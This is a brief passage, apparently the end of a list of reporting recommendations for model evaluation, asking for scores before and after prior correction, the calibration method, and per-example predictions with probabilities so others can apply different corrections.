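- The scores before and after any prior correction, the shares or estimated preference behind it, and the method of calibration.
- The model's prediction for every example, with probabilities where available, so that other people can apply a different mixture or correction.
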